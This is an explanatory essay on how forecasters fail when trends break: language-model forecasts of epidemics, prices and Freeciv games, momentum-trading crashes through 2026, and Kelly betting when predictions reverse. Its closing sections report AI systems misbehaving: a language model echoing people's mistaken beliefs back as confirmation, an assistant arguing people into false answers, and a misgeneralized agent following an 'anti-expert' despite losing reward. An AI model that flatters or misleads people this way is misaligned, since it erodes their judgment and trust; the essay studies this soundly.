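The number of infected people grows as long as β·S/N is greater than γ. Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. At first nearly everyone can catch the disease, so infections grow by about 20% a day. They start to fall once two-thirds of the population has caught it, or one-third if a lockdown halves β. A forecaster who only extended the early curve would predict 237 times as many infections after 30 days. Starting from 20,000 infections, the forecast would be 4.7 million, even in a population of one million.

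The models received 60 days of rising numbers with no label, so nothing directly indicated that the numbers described an epidemic. In each simulation, transmission dropped by 30% to 70% on a random day between day 70 and day 149. The models forecast daily cases 30 to 210 days ahead. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62.

In a control test, the numbers rose in a straight line, crashed, and then resumed the same trend, and the correlation was +0.61. (Both figures include one small model from outside the main group. Without it, they are −0.57 and +0.59.) In another version, the numbers never recovered from the crash, and the more capable models still did better. So a sudden break alone doesn't produce the effect. The study didn't test accelerating growth that continued, where high forecasts might have been right.

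More capable models also differ in who made them and how, so a correlation can't show that capability itself is responsible. The researchers therefore compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each before and after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The table gives the average error for forecasts 210 days ahead, leaving out the most extreme series.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Epidemics | Straight line without a crash |
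| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller, before further training | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| Smaller, after further training | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| Larger, before further training | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| Larger, after further training | 36 quadrillion | 5.8 |

Both size and further training made the epidemic forecasts worse. An error of 36 quadrillion is absurd, because no simulated population exceeded one million. But these models had to continue a bare list of numbers, an odd task for a model trained as an assistant, instead of giving five estimates. The averages also hide a lot of variation. In the smaller model, further training raised the median error only from about 190 to 230, but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics.

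### Real epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

The effect also appeared in real data, with a correlation of −0.49 for COVID-19 case counts. The researchers found the same pattern in house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but they treat those results as evidence only of the effect's direction because the samples are small. They chose all three subjects because the growth was already known to have ended, so the results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use.

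The measles data avoid that problem because the researchers used every series with enough data and a peak above 50 cases, without selecting for a break. The data cover 1,339 outbreaks in US states over 35 seasons, from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. The correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 for 20 weeks.

This is moderate evidence, and it depends partly on which models are compared. Leaving out the three Mistral models, which forecast measles unusually well, weakened the 16-week correlation to −0.20, which could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers picked one model at random from each release family, the correlation was negative in all 10,000 selections.

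The effect did not appear for influenza. Flu outbreaks also grow quickly and then decline, so this pattern alone doesn't always make more capable models forecast worse.

### Higher upper estimates, unchanged lower ones

The researchers also tested the models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. In the set-up described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities up to 210 turns later. The researchers then continue the game to see what happens.

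In 91% of these games, the treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak. The number of known technologies can never fall. At the longest horizon, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.46 for treasuries and +0.22 for technologies, but the second figure is too small to distinguish from chance.

More capable models detected the growth more precisely and raised their upper estimates to follow it. Their lower estimates showed no trend with capability and were often too high, so the forecasts allowed far too little for a collapse. In one analysis, about half of the treasuries at the longest horizons ended below the model's 10th-percentile estimate, when only a tenth should have.

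However, raising the upper estimates improved calibration at the 90% level for the Freeciv quantities that could decline. At the longest horizon, an average of 39% of those outcomes were above the models' 90% estimates, when only 10% should have been. For measles at 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above the 90% estimate, so the models usually forecast too few cases.

Rare but enormous overshoots therefore probably explain the measles result better, since it can't mean that capable models forecast too much growth in most seasons. Three of the more capable models had average errors above 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models' errors averaged about 400.

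### Scoring one threshold or the whole range

Whether a forecast like this looks good depends on the scoring method. In an invented example, two forecasters predict how many measles cases a state will report in 16 weeks.

| Forecaster | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Bold | 50 | 200 | 600 | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The state later reports 700 cases. One way to score the forecasts is to use the probability each forecaster gave to there being more than 500 cases. If we draw straight lines between their estimates, the cautious forecaster gave this a 21% chance and the bold one 56%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The bold forecaster does much better, scoring 0.19 to the cautious one's 0.62.

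Another way is to score all five estimates. If y is the outcome and q is the estimate at level τ, the penalty is τ·(y − q) when the estimate is too low and (1 − τ)·(q − y) when it is too high.

| Estimate | Penalty for cautious | Penalty for bold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65 | 65 |
| 25% | 150 | 125 |
| 50% | 250 | 50 |
| 75% | 225 | 575 |
| 90% | 10 | 1,930 |
| Average | 140 | 549 |

The bold forecaster now does almost four times worse. Its middle estimate was much better, but its 90% estimate was so high that the error from it outweighed everything else.

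The study used the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. In the example, the bold forecaster gives a 19% chance of more than 10,000 cases. The Brier score for that threshold is only 0.035, but the total also includes similar small penalties at thousands of other thresholds, far above any that people would normally ask about.

Merrill and colleagues found this reversal in the models' actual forecasts. They took the five estimates each model gave for the Freeciv quantities that could decline and scored them both ways. The correlation with capability was +0.50 at a single threshold and −0.51 over the whole range. For measles, they tried nine thresholds, and more capable models did better at every one.

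The score that matters depends on the decision. A hospital that only needs to know whether to open an extra ward at 500 cases should prefer the bold forecaster. But if a hospital buys enough beds to cover that forecaster's 90% estimate, it will buy 20,000 beds for 700 patients.

The bold forecaster wins again, by 0.12 to 0.16, if the penalties use the logarithm of the number of cases, which makes ten times too high as large an error as ten times too low. Merrill and colleagues argue that a score should reflect the absolute size of an overshoot. That makes sense for beds or money, but it also lets a few absurd forecasts determine a model's rank.

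### Causal knowledge that models stated but did not use

The models may have lacked the knowledge they needed to forecast hyperinflation, or they may have had it and failed to use it. The researchers asked four models what was happening in each country's economy during the 12 episodes. The models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Both misses were for Indonesia in 1993–97, where the models correctly described the boom before the currency collapsed. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable model, recognised all 12 crises.

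Naming the country and period did not fix the forecasts. One model's response mentioned currency reform as a possibility, then gave a forecast about seven million times too high. A currency reform can end hyperinflation by changing the conditions under which prices have been rising, so the response had included the kind of event that would make the trend useless for forecasting.

If a model assigned a 30% chance to a reform soon stopping prices from rising, its 10th and 25th percentile estimates should both be close to current prices. Causal knowledge of a possible break should therefore appear in the lower estimates, which are the ones that didn't change as models became more capable.

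But the 46 correct answers are weak evidence of unused causal knowledge. Recognising hyperinflation doesn't require knowing what will end it or when, and the label alone is a reason to expect prices to keep rising. The currency-reform example is stronger evidence, but it is only one forecast.

Telling the models what a series described largely corrected the problem for COVID-19 and reduced it for housing, measles and the simulated epidemics. The models may have memorized how COVID-19 developed, in which case that improvement would be weak evidence of causal reasoning. For hyperinflation, however, an explicit hint about a change of regime made the forecasts worse.

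FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives a clearer example. The company, which builds AI forecasting systems, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 whether the Council of the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had done so in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment in each of two runs. No amendment came until March 2026.

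The earlier amendments had been leading up to a mid-October deadline, and the September package was a comprehensive overhaul timed to meet it. The agent found all this in its research and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action. This was a good causal reason to expect a break, but the agent gave it almost no weight and dismissed a long pause because it "contradicts established patterns". The log loss on this forecast was 3.0, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%.

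In another of the company's examples, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. The agent had noted that the governing party was ahead in an election six days away. A win for that party would normally strengthen the currency. The party won, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and it ended the year down only about 5%.

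Both examples come from a set of 1,417 questions about past events. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) built the set for *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* so that agents could research each question in a fixed archive of 15 million documents. The cases in the FutureSearch post come from known failures, and the post doesn't include how common they are, except that the opposite error is rarer. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong on one in 20 of its 95% forecasts. The examples show that an agent can override its own causal reasoning, but not how often it does.

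Models can make some use of causal information when someone states the change directly. In Freeciv, researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on, which lets them score forecasts of P(Y | do(X)). Lee and colleagues either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models they tested forecast the altered games better, on average, when told about the change. But in a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360 when the model was told about the switch to a republic, and stayed almost the same with an empty condition. These demonstrations were too small to settle how well models reason about interventions.

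Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with staff at the institute, describes an earlier test in which AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

### Strong results in forecasting contests

AI systems have done very well on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. On 5 September, an AI system became the first to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to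 the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Good Judgment, which provides clients with forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although teams usually do better. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

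Even if AI systems have reached parity, this doesn't contradict the study by Merrill and colleagues. On ForecastBench, systems estimate the probability of an event, and the study also found that more capable models did better on this kind of question. The leading systems can also search for current information and combine several models, whereas the models in the study worked from the numbers or report in their prompt.

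Claude Opus 5 also scored slightly better than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on numeric questions. FutureSearch gives them error scores of 0.128 and 0.135 on a set of 371 questions, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gain may be chance. Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, which describes the benchmark, explains that the benchmark averages numeric scores with Brier scores on a common scale. A single enormous overshoot therefore probably hurts a model's score much less on this benchmark than in the study.

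*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents based on eight leading models and found that, on about a quarter of 287 questions, they did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always gave their chosen answer a 75% chance would also do worse than 50% on a quarter of questions, so the kinds of error are more informative than this share. Agents sometimes preferred unofficial reports to newer official statements, followed a public consensus that turned out to be wrong, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case.

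### What remains untested

Most of the study's time-series tests used the lowest reasoning setting, so the models had little chance to reason about what might end the growth. The researchers partly checked this by rerunning three of the most capable models on 300 measles series with much more reasoning, and the long-range correlations changed by at most about 0.03. In Freeciv, the effect was stronger among the 11 models that reasoned by default (−0.56, compared with −0.42 for all models), though 11 models is too few to be sure. Too little reasoning doesn't seem to be the main cause, but nobody has repeated the full measles test with reasoning turned on.

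The study also doesn't cover later models, such as Claude Opus 5. No independent group appears to have replicated it. The Freeciv paper comes from the same three researchers and uses the same kind of games, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Models trained to distrust all growth would underestimate trends that continue. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, and that extending the trend would often have worked better than relying on historical base rates. A forecaster needs some way to tell which trends are about to break.

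The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Depending on how the institute scores them, the results could show whether newer systems still overshoot by so much.

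## Momentum trading when past losers overtake past winners

Momentum traders also bet that recent trends will continue. They buy the shares that rose most over the past year and bet against those that did worst, so they profit when the first group does better than the second. Ranking the shares requires only past prices, so a trader can follow the strategy without knowing why any share rose. It has made money on average for most of the past century, but a few times the past losers have beaten the past winners by a huge margin for months.

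A trader bets against a share by selling it short, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. The trader gains if the price falls. If the price doubles, the trader loses as much as the share was originally worth, and the possible loss has no upper limit.

In *Momentum Crashes*, Daniel and Moskowitz (2014) tested the strategy on US shares from 1927 to March 2013. At the end of each month they ranked shares by their return over the past year, leaving out the latest month because one-month returns tend to reverse. They bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. Before trading costs, the winners earned 15.3% a year more than a safe deposit, the losers earned 2.5% less, and the market as a whole earned about 7.7% more. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its volatility, was 0.60, compared with 0.41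 for the market. Other researchers have found momentum in currencies, commodities and bonds, and in share prices going back to 1801.

### Why past winners tend to keep winning

One explanation for momentum traders' profits is that prices take time to fully reflect good news. A trading-firm researcher quoted in the Hindustan Times' *The Sudden Unraveling of Wall Street’s Momentum Trade* says that a huge pension fund can't change its holdings in a day, and that people tend to sell winners too early and keep losers too long. Another explanation is that people chase past returns, and their buying pushes rising shares above what they are worth.

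Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Momentum Crashes* (2014) adds a third explanation for momentum profits, which is that investors earn them for accepting the risk of a disastrous reversal. This explanation appeals to people who think markets are efficient.

All three explanations predict that winners will usually keep winning, so a long record of profits does little to show which is right. They differ on when the profits should stop. Slow adjustment ends once the news has reached everyone, whereas prices that buyers have pushed too high must eventually fall.

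### The reversals of 1932 and 2009

Daniel and Moskowitz found two especially severe reversals, both of which began as the market recovered from a collapse.

| Period | Past losers | Past winners | Whole market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July and August 1932 | +232% | +32% | +82% |
| March to May 2009 | +163% | +8% | +26% |

The winners rose in both periods, but the losers rose so much more that shorting them caused large losses. The strategy lost 61% in July 1932 and 74% in August. A trader who reinvested what was left in August would have lost about 90% over the two months.

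For months at a time, past losers earned higher returns than past winners, the reverse of what the ranking predicted. Daniel and Moskowitz list the strategy's 15 worst months. The market rose in all of them, and 14 came after it had fallen over the previous two years.

### A bet against recovery

A share's beta measures how far it tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose a bank has a beta of 2, a food retailer has a beta of 0.5, and neither has any news of its own. If the market falls 30% over a year, the retailer loses 15% and the bank loses 60%, so the retailer ranks as a "winner" and the bank as a "loser". A momentum trader then buys $100 of the retailer's shares and shorts $100 of the bank's.

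| Market's next move | Retailer | Bank | Trader's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls 20% | −10% | −40% | Gains $30 |
| Rises 20% | +10% | +40% | Loses $30 |

After the market falls, the shares most sensitive to it are at the bottom of the ranking, so the ranking has sorted the two shares by their sensitivity to the market. The trader meant to bet on the better company, but buying the less sensitive share and shorting the more sensitive one is a bet that the market will keep falling.

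Something similar happened in real portfolios. In March 2009, the losers included Citigroup, Bank of America, Ford and General Motors, and had fallen an average of 84% from their peaks. The winners included AutoZone, a chain of car-parts shops. After major market falls, the losers' beta could rise above 3 and the winners' could fall below 0.5.

Debt can make the bet against past losers worse. If a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million, its shares are worth the difference, $40 million. If its assets fall to $65 million, the shares are worth $5 million. A 20% recovery in the assets raises the shares to $18 million, a gain of 260%. But if the assets fall another 20% instead, the shares can lose no more than 100%, because shareholders don't have to repay the debts themselves. A short seller therefore risks losing $13 million to gain $5 million.

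The portfolio's actual returns showed the same asymmetry. Daniel and Moskowitz estimated that, in months following a two-year market fall, the portfolio's beta was −0.70 when the market fell and −1.51 when it rose. At those betas, a 10% market fall would add about 7 percentage points to the portfolio's return, and a 10% rise would subtract about 15.

Debt can't be the whole explanation, because commodities, which have no debt, showed the same pattern. Market sensitivity doesn't explain all the poor results either. After adjusting for it, momentum earned about 2% a month in ordinary times and roughly nothing after a two-year market fall. Daniel and Moskowitz suggest that frightened investors may focus on possible losses and undervalue the worst-hit shares, but they leave this for further research.

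### Why an obvious repair failed

If the portfolio is a bet against recovery, a trader could cancel the bet by also buying the whole market. An earlier study by Grundy and Martin seemed to show that this worked very well, even in the 1930s. However, it set the size of the purchase using betas estimated partly from the following months, which a trader could not have known at the time. The portfolio's beta became most negative when the market rose, so using these estimates in effect meant buying more of the market ahead of a rise.

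Daniel and Moskowitz repeated the calculation using only the previous 42 days of returns, which a trader could have known at the time. With this change, the repair made losses worse between 1927 and 1939 and gave no improvement over the whole record. A trader who understood the mechanism would also have needed to know how strong it was about to become.

Their own strategy changes the size of the bet instead:

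stake = k · μ / σ²

Here μ is the return the trader expects from momentum next month, σ is its expected volatility, and k sets the overall level of risk. The trader expects a lower return when the market has fallen over two years and has recently been volatile. If μ is 2% and σ is 5%, μ/σ² is 8. If μ is −1% and σ is 15%, μ/σ² is about −0.44, so the trader makes a much smaller bet in the opposite direction, buying losers and selling winners. A simpler method, which keeps the bet's expected volatility constant, would cut the bet by two-thirds in this example without reversing it.

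The adjusted strategy roughly doubled the Sharpe ratio for US shares over the full record and did better than both alternatives in each of four shorter periods. The table gives Sharpe ratios for some of the other tests, which begin between 1972 and 1990 and end in 2013.

| Market | Fixed stake | Constant volatility | Adjusted stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US shares | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| European shares | 0.46 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
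| Japanese shares | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Commodities | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Government bonds | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The improvement in so many markets makes luck a less likely explanation. But Daniel and Moskowitz estimated their volatility model from the whole US record, including the crashes it was supposed to anticipate, and a trader in June 1932 would not have had that data.

### The reversal of 2026

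The most recent reversal followed a boom in AI-related shares. The S&P 500 Momentum Index, which selects S&P 500 companies by a momentum score, gained 44% in the second quarter of 2026, its best quarter on record. It then fell more than 9% between 1 July and late August while the S&P 500 rose 2.8%, according to the Hindustan Times. Bank of America estimated that July was the second-worst month for momentum in about 40 years, after April 2009.

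That ranking depends on the measure. In Daniel and Moskowitz's figures, January 2001 was worse than April 2009, so Bank of America must have used a different portfolio. 卜, in *“YOLO”散户反被套*, describes July as momentum's worst setback in only four years. The S&P index also leaves out the bets against losers, and hedge funds that made those bets did worse than the index. Shares in Moderna, one of the most heavily shorted companies, rose about 150% in August after good news about a cancer vaccine. On 19 August, computer-driven funds that buy some shares and short others had their worst day in more than two years. Goldman Sachs attributed about half the losses to momentum.

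AI shares fell again in October. Hazeltree's *Hedge Funds Shift Positioning in October Amid Sharp Rotation* (2026) reports that a leading index of chip companies fell roughly 16%. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, but a version that weights every company equally gained about 5%, so many other shares were rising. Market-neutral funds, which try to make money whichever way the market moves, lost 2.48%, their worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*.

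The whole market fell in November. On the 5th, the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 dropped 6.4%, according to cash.ch (2026). Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost 23% in the week to 20 November, and hedge funds had their worst week since April 2025, according to Sada El-Balad's *صناديق التحوط العالمية تتكبد أكبر خسارة أسبوعية منذ أبريل 2025*.

Hedge funds favoured momentum shares more heavily in June than they had for several years, but by 23 November they were betting against them on balance, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*. That day the S&P 500 rose 4.7% and Nvidia rose 31%, according to *Gewinne in New York* (2026). The S&P 500 finished November down 3.1%, after being down almost 9% on the 20th, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst November Since 2008* (2026).

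The autumn figures are only indirect evidence about momentum because they describe AI shares and hedge funds. A momentum portfolio replaces its holdings as the ranking changes, so it may have held far fewer AI shares in November than in June. The figures therefore don't show whether the past year's losers kept beating its winners.

### Does 2026 fit the earlier mechanism?

The summer reversal doesn't fit the explanation for 1932 and 2009, because the market had not collapsed beforehand. On 21 August, the S&P 500 was about 16% higher than nine months earlier. After a long rise, the most sensitive shares tend to be among the winners, so a momentum portfolio is more likely to be a bet that the market will keep rising. The market did rise between July and late August, which should have helped the portfolio.

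A broader version of the mechanism fits better. Ranking shares by past returns fills the portfolio with whatever did well during the ranking period, which meant shares that hold up in a slump in early 2009 and AI shares in June 2026. A portfolio of many companies can therefore become one large bet that nobody explicitly chose. Such a bet can fail while the average share is rising, as October's figures show.

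Only one of the 15 worst months is a close precedent. In January 2001, during the collapse of the internet boom, the strategy lost 49% even though the market had gained 11% over the previous two years. But a single case is weak support, and the broader explanation is also less useful for forecasting. Some group of shares always leads the ranking, so a trader can't predict when a leading group will fall just from knowing that there is one.

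Daniel and Moskowitz's adjusted strategy would probably have given only partial protection in July. The market had not fallen over the previous two years, so the strategy's forecast return would have dropped little, and it would have reduced its position only as momentum became more volatile.

The rebound on 23 November looked more like 2009 on a small scale, because some of the shares that had fallen hardest rose most. But some of those shares, including the memory-chip maker Micron, had risen so much earlier in the year that they might still have ranked as winners over 12 months. In that case the rebound would have helped a momentum portfolio.

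### Crowding and borrowed money

A trade is crowded when many traders hold the same positions and may all want to close them at once. Borrowing makes this more dangerous. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million, so it holds $400 million of shares. A fall of 1.25% costs it $5 million, leaving it with $95 million of its own and $395 million of shares. To keep its holdings at four times its own money, it must cut them to $380 million by selling $15 million of shares. These sales may push down the price of shares that other funds also hold.

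Loss limits can have the same effect. Many funds that divide their money among teams of traders make a team start selling after it loses 5% and may close it after it loses 7.5%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds*. These limits protect each fund, but if several teams hold the same shares, one team's sales can push the next over its limit.

Crowding also affects the ranking. When momentum traders buy a rising share, they help raise its price, which improves its position in the next ranking. The feedback resembles that of the car whose dashboard light showed its own braking. A popular share's past returns come partly from earlier momentum buying, and the ranking doesn't separate that from the effect of good news about the company.

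There is good evidence that the trade was crowded in 2026. Goldman Sachs found that three broad types of hedge fund, which are supposed to invest differently, all lost more than 0.8% on each of three days that year. No such day occurred between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2025, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026). In mid-October, funds were mostly selling shares they already owned rather than making new bets against shares. CNA (2026) reported that borrowing by small investors in South Korea had also amplified price movements early in the summer.

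It is less clear how much crowding contributed to the fall. Doubts about whether AI spending would pay off gave investors a reason to sell even without borrowed money, and Moderna's vaccine news had nothing to do with crowding, although heavy bets against the company made the news costlier for funds. Goldman Sachs thought that funds' selling had contributed to the turmoil in November, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026). But the Hindustan Times article argues that hedge funds were not to blame for the plunge on 5 November, because they had little left to sell and had sold more on six days in the previous month.

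Trend-following funds, which trade mainly on the direction of prices, may have added to the selling later. On 25 November, etnet's *股市反覆太快，高盛料商品交易顧問未來數天或拋售680億美元股票* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that these funds might sell $68 billion of shares over the next five trading days, because the trend signals they follow had not yet turned. The S&P 500 still rose 5.6% that week, so if the funds sold as expected, other investors were willing to buy at rising prices.

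### Are these losses the known price of a profitable strategy?

Many momentum traders would deny that these losses show a failure of understanding. "Any strategy has disappointing periods," Antti Ilmanen of AQR, an investment firm, told the Hindustan Times. The long-run profits in Daniel and Moskowitz's record already include the losses of 1932 and 2009. Someone who bought the S&P 500 Momentum Index at the start of April 2026 was about 30% ahead in late August, despite the summer fall. Unlike Russell's chicken, which had no warning, a trader who knows how bad past crashes were can bet little enough to survive another.

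This is a good defence of using momentum, but a weaker one of always betting the same amount. If traders earned their profits by accepting the risk of a crash, they should expect a higher return when that risk is greatest. Daniel and Moskowitz found the opposite. Expected returns were lowest in volatile markets after a long fall, and a strategy that cut its bets then earned more for the risk it took. Some of the losses therefore look avoidable, at least with hindsight. (Moskowitz has a working relationship with AQR, which invests in momentum, so he and Ilmanen both have an interest in the strategy's reputation.)

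The defence also assumes that the trader can wait. The paper portfolio of 1932 continued after losing about 90%, so its long-run average includes the profits of later decades. A real fund might have had to stop when its lenders wanted their money back, and its investors would have taken the loss and missed the later gains.

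## Why a run of reversed predictions can do more harm than one bad forecast

A fund that loses 90% of its money has to grow tenfold to get back to where it started. A careful fund would never lose that much on one bet, but it could lose more over a dozen bets if its predictions reversed and nobody noticed.

### How the losses compound

Suppose an agent makes a series of bets at even odds, so it gains its stake when its prediction is right and loses it when the prediction is wrong. It is right 75% of the time. If it stakes a fraction f of its capital, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. When a share p of the bets win, the typical growth factor per bet is

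G = (1 + f)^p · (1 − f)^(1 − p)

The best stake maximizes the logarithm of G, which is p·ln(1 + f) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − f). Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which simplifies to f = 2p − 1. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, described this rule in 1956. At 75% accuracy, the best stake is half the agent's capital each time, and G is then about 1.14.

The table shows what 1 unit of capital becomes after ten bets at that stake if the share of wins matches the agent's accuracy.

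| Ten bets | Capital at the end |
| --- | --- |
| All at 75% accuracy | 3.70 |
| Nine typical bets at 75%, then one certain loss | 1.62 |
| All at 50% accuracy | 0.24 |
| All at 25% accuracy (reversed) | 0.015 |

The agent is still ahead after one bad forecast, but after ten reversed ones it has lost 98.5% of its capital, about as much as it would lose in six straight losing bets. A win multiplies capital by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so each bet that changes from a win to a loss divides the final capital by three. Reversal changes five bets in ten, so the final capital in the first and last rows differs by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

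Log loss measures the same damage. Under Kelly's rule at even odds, each bet changes the logarithm of the agent's capital by ln 2 (0.69) minus the log loss. At 75% accuracy the log loss averages 0.56, so the capital grows. After the reversal it averages 1.11, so the capital shrinks by about a third per bet.

Staking a fraction of current capital reduces the losses from a losing run, because the bets shrink with the capital. An agent that always staked half of its starting capital would be bankrupt once it had two more losses than wins.

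### Why the agent is slow to notice

The agent could protect itself by lowering its stake, but it will do so only if its estimate of its own accuracy falls. Suppose it bases that estimate on all its past bets and has won 750 of 1,000. After n reversed bets, the estimate is (750 + 0.25n)/(1,000 + n), which falls below one half only when n exceeds 1,000. After ten reversed bets, the agent still stakes 49% of the little it has left.

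An agent that considers the possibility of reversal does much better. Suppose it gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that its predictions have just reversed, so the odds are 1 to 999. A loss is three times as likely under reversal (75% against 25%), so each loss triples the odds and each win divides them by three. The odds become even when losses outnumber wins by about 6.3. With reversed predictions, losses gain on wins by an average of one every two bets, so this takes about 13 bets. By then, an agent still betting the old stakes would have lost about 99.5% of its capital.

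Lowering the stakes as suspicion grows helps only a little. After eight reversed bets, of which it lost six, this agent still puts the chance of reversal at only 7.5% and stakes over 42% of its capital. By the time it considers a reversal as likely as not, it has about 1% of its capital left, twice what it would have had if it had kept its original stakes.

A more suspicious agent would keep more of its capital. If it initially gave a reversal a 1-in-10 chance, it would consider one as likely as not after about four bets. It would then have 19% of its capital left, even if it hadn't reduced its stakes. If the reversal never came, this suspicion would reduce its final capital by about a tenth, which seems a reasonable trade. But a reversal could begin at any time, so the agent would have to stay suspicious and keep giving up some of its gains.

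If the agent assigns zero probability to a reversal, it never detects one. Each loss triples the odds it gives to a reversal, but tripling zero still gives zero, so the agent attributes every loss to bad luck.

Slow adjustment also shows up in trained models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, on a choice between two slot machines. The first paid out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 choices the payout rates swapped. An agent that initially gave such a swap a 1-in-1,000 chance and kept playing the first machine would consider it as likely as not after about eight more choices. Centaur's preference shifted only weakly, and by very different amounts from run to run, although its training data included a similar task with several reversals. But Centaur was built to imitate people,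 so this is only indirect evidence about systems built to win.

### Harm that doesn't come from betting

Reversed predictions can also do harm where no money is at stake, because the usual ways of coping with error stop working. People often combine several forecasts so that their mistakes cancel. If nine forecasters make independent mistakes and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time, but that falls to 5% if each is right only 25% of the time. Combining the forecasts then makes the answer worse because the errors are in the same direction, as they were in Google Flu Trends' long run of overestimates.

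A shared error can also look like agreement between independent sources. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of people who learn from a language model while it learns from them. Developers train such models on people's preferences as though the models' earlier advice had not shaped those preferences. A model can then repeat a person's mistaken belief back to them and seem to confirm it.

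Later decisions can also depend on earlier errors. A shop that orders too much stock after one wrong forecast can sell the excess at a discount. But if it receives forecasts of rising demand all year while demand is falling, it may hire staff and lease a bigger space, and correcting the forecasts won't undo those commitments.

A good record makes this worse because it gives people a reason to keep relying on the predictions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with a language model, and then answer again. In the first experiment, the assistant argued for the right answer in some participants' first four conversations. When it argued for a false answer in the fifth, 24 of these participants moved an average of 46 points towards that answer on the study's confidence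 measure. The 21 participants whose assistant had been right half the time moved an average of 23 points. The groups were small, and the last question was the one each participant had felt least sure about, so they had little reason to resist.

People learned to distrust an assistant that was always wrong only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation, so a run of errors doesn't warn people who never learn the outcomes. With this feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that was always right. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

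### An agent that follows a misleading partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that kept making mistakes despite receiving feedback. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. It gains a point for each correct sphere and loses one for each incorrect one. In training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route after the partner left.

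For the test, the researchers replaced this partner with an "anti-expert", which visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere and kept losing points. It did far worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually score 0 or 1. It still got round obstacles easily. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so in principle it could have recognised the mistake, stopped following and tried other routes.

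*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier paper on the same agent, includes a case closer to the betting example. The agent's partner took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent kept following. The paper shows only one such game, so we can't tell how often this would happen. The agent handled random moves better than this consistent error, even though its partners in training had made no random moves. It could work out and remember the right route when up to 30% of the partner's moves were random, and could still succeed by following when half were.

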